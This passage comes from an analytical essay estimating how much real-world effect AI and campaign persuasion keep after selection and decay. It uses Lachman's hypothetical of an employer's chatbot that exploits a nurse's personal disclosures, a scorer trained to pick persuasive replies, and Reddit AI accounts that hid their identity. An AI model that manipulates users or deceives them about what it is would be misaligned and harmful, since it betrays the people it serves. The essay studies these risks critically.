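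These figures are also generous because the 1.7 per cent includes everyone who replied, even with a single word, while the 0.6 pp comes from conversations that averaged seven turns. If only a fifth of the people who replied had a conversation like that, selection would add about eight votes.

After a month, about a 150th of the survey effect remains in the example, similar to the hundredth that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for campaign ads. Two different kinds of persuasion therefore seem to lose most of their effect between a survey and the field. A few dozen votes per million might still be worth having in a close election in a large country, but the campaign would do far better by finding more people who will talk.

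### Could selection at scale change this?

Richard Lachman takes the opposite view in Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), arguing that low reply rates are a problem for campaigns but not for chatbots people already use. He imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, divorce and debts. Her hospital is short-staffed, and she asks the chatbot whether to accept extra shifts for reduced pay. She started the conversation, so the chatbot already has her attention, and nobody else will see its answer.

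Lachman also argues that such systems can learn from each interaction and refine their manipulation in real time. A scorer that chooses among candidate messages would be an obvious way to build such a system, though he doesn't describe one. A company could record which replies worked, train a scorer on them and use it in later conversations. In support, he cites unnamed studies in which personalized content was 65 per cent more persuasive than messages from humans or non-personalized AI. That is far above the gain of about 5 per cent in the largest controlled test, though his point about access doesn't depend on the figure.

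Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives another reason to expect AI to be more persuasive in real deployments: experiments may not show the models at their most persuasive. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the AI accounts in the Reddit field experiment reached the 98th. The Reddit accounts lied about who they were, and Linch expects people with bad intentions to let their AIs do the same.

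However, the jump from 78 to 98 is weak evidence because the Reddit system also used selection and, in its highest-scoring groups, two models besides GPT-4o. The two tests also used different measures, since one relied on contractors' ratings and the other on deltas. Even Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and estimates that current AI is, overall, more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional.

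If half of a population talked to an assistant that selected its replies for persuasion, a 0.6 pp gain among users would average 0.3 pp across everyone, about thirty times the gain from the texting campaign in the worked example. Repeated conversations could increase the gain further. If users had one conversation a month and 40 per cent of the accumulated change lasted until the next, the gain among them would build up to 0.6 / (1 − 0.4), or 1 pp. Opinion change may last longer than this assumes. At 40 per cent a month, only 1 per cent would remain after five months, but the expert study found that about 15 per cent remained after five to ten months.

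But the calculation also assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject persuades as well as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and the best evidence so far suggests the assumption is wrong. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views. Lachman's nurse may be easier to influence than those participants, since she has asked for advice on a decision she hasn't made yet.

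A company that wanted to improve its scorer would also have trouble finding out which replies persuaded people. An assistant can record whether the nurse takes the shifts, if the hospital's software reports it, but it normally has no record of what she thinks about a tax or how she votes. It does have a record of whether she replies and how long she stays in the conversation. A scorer trained on that engagement data would select for replies that keep people talking, which may not change their minds.

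For a campaign, engagement is scarcer than persuasion. Raising the reply rate from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent would increase the total effect by about as much as adding 0.6 pp to a conversation's 10 pp effect. A campaign could detect the higher reply rate by sending about 270,000 texts of each version and counting the replies. To detect the 0.6 pp gain in persuasion at the same reply rate, it would have to text about 580,000 people in each group and get everyone who replied to fill in an opinion survey. Campaigns are therefore more likely to select opening messages for replies than later messages for persuasion, though the extra people a catchier opening brings in may be harder to persuade than those who would have replied anyway.
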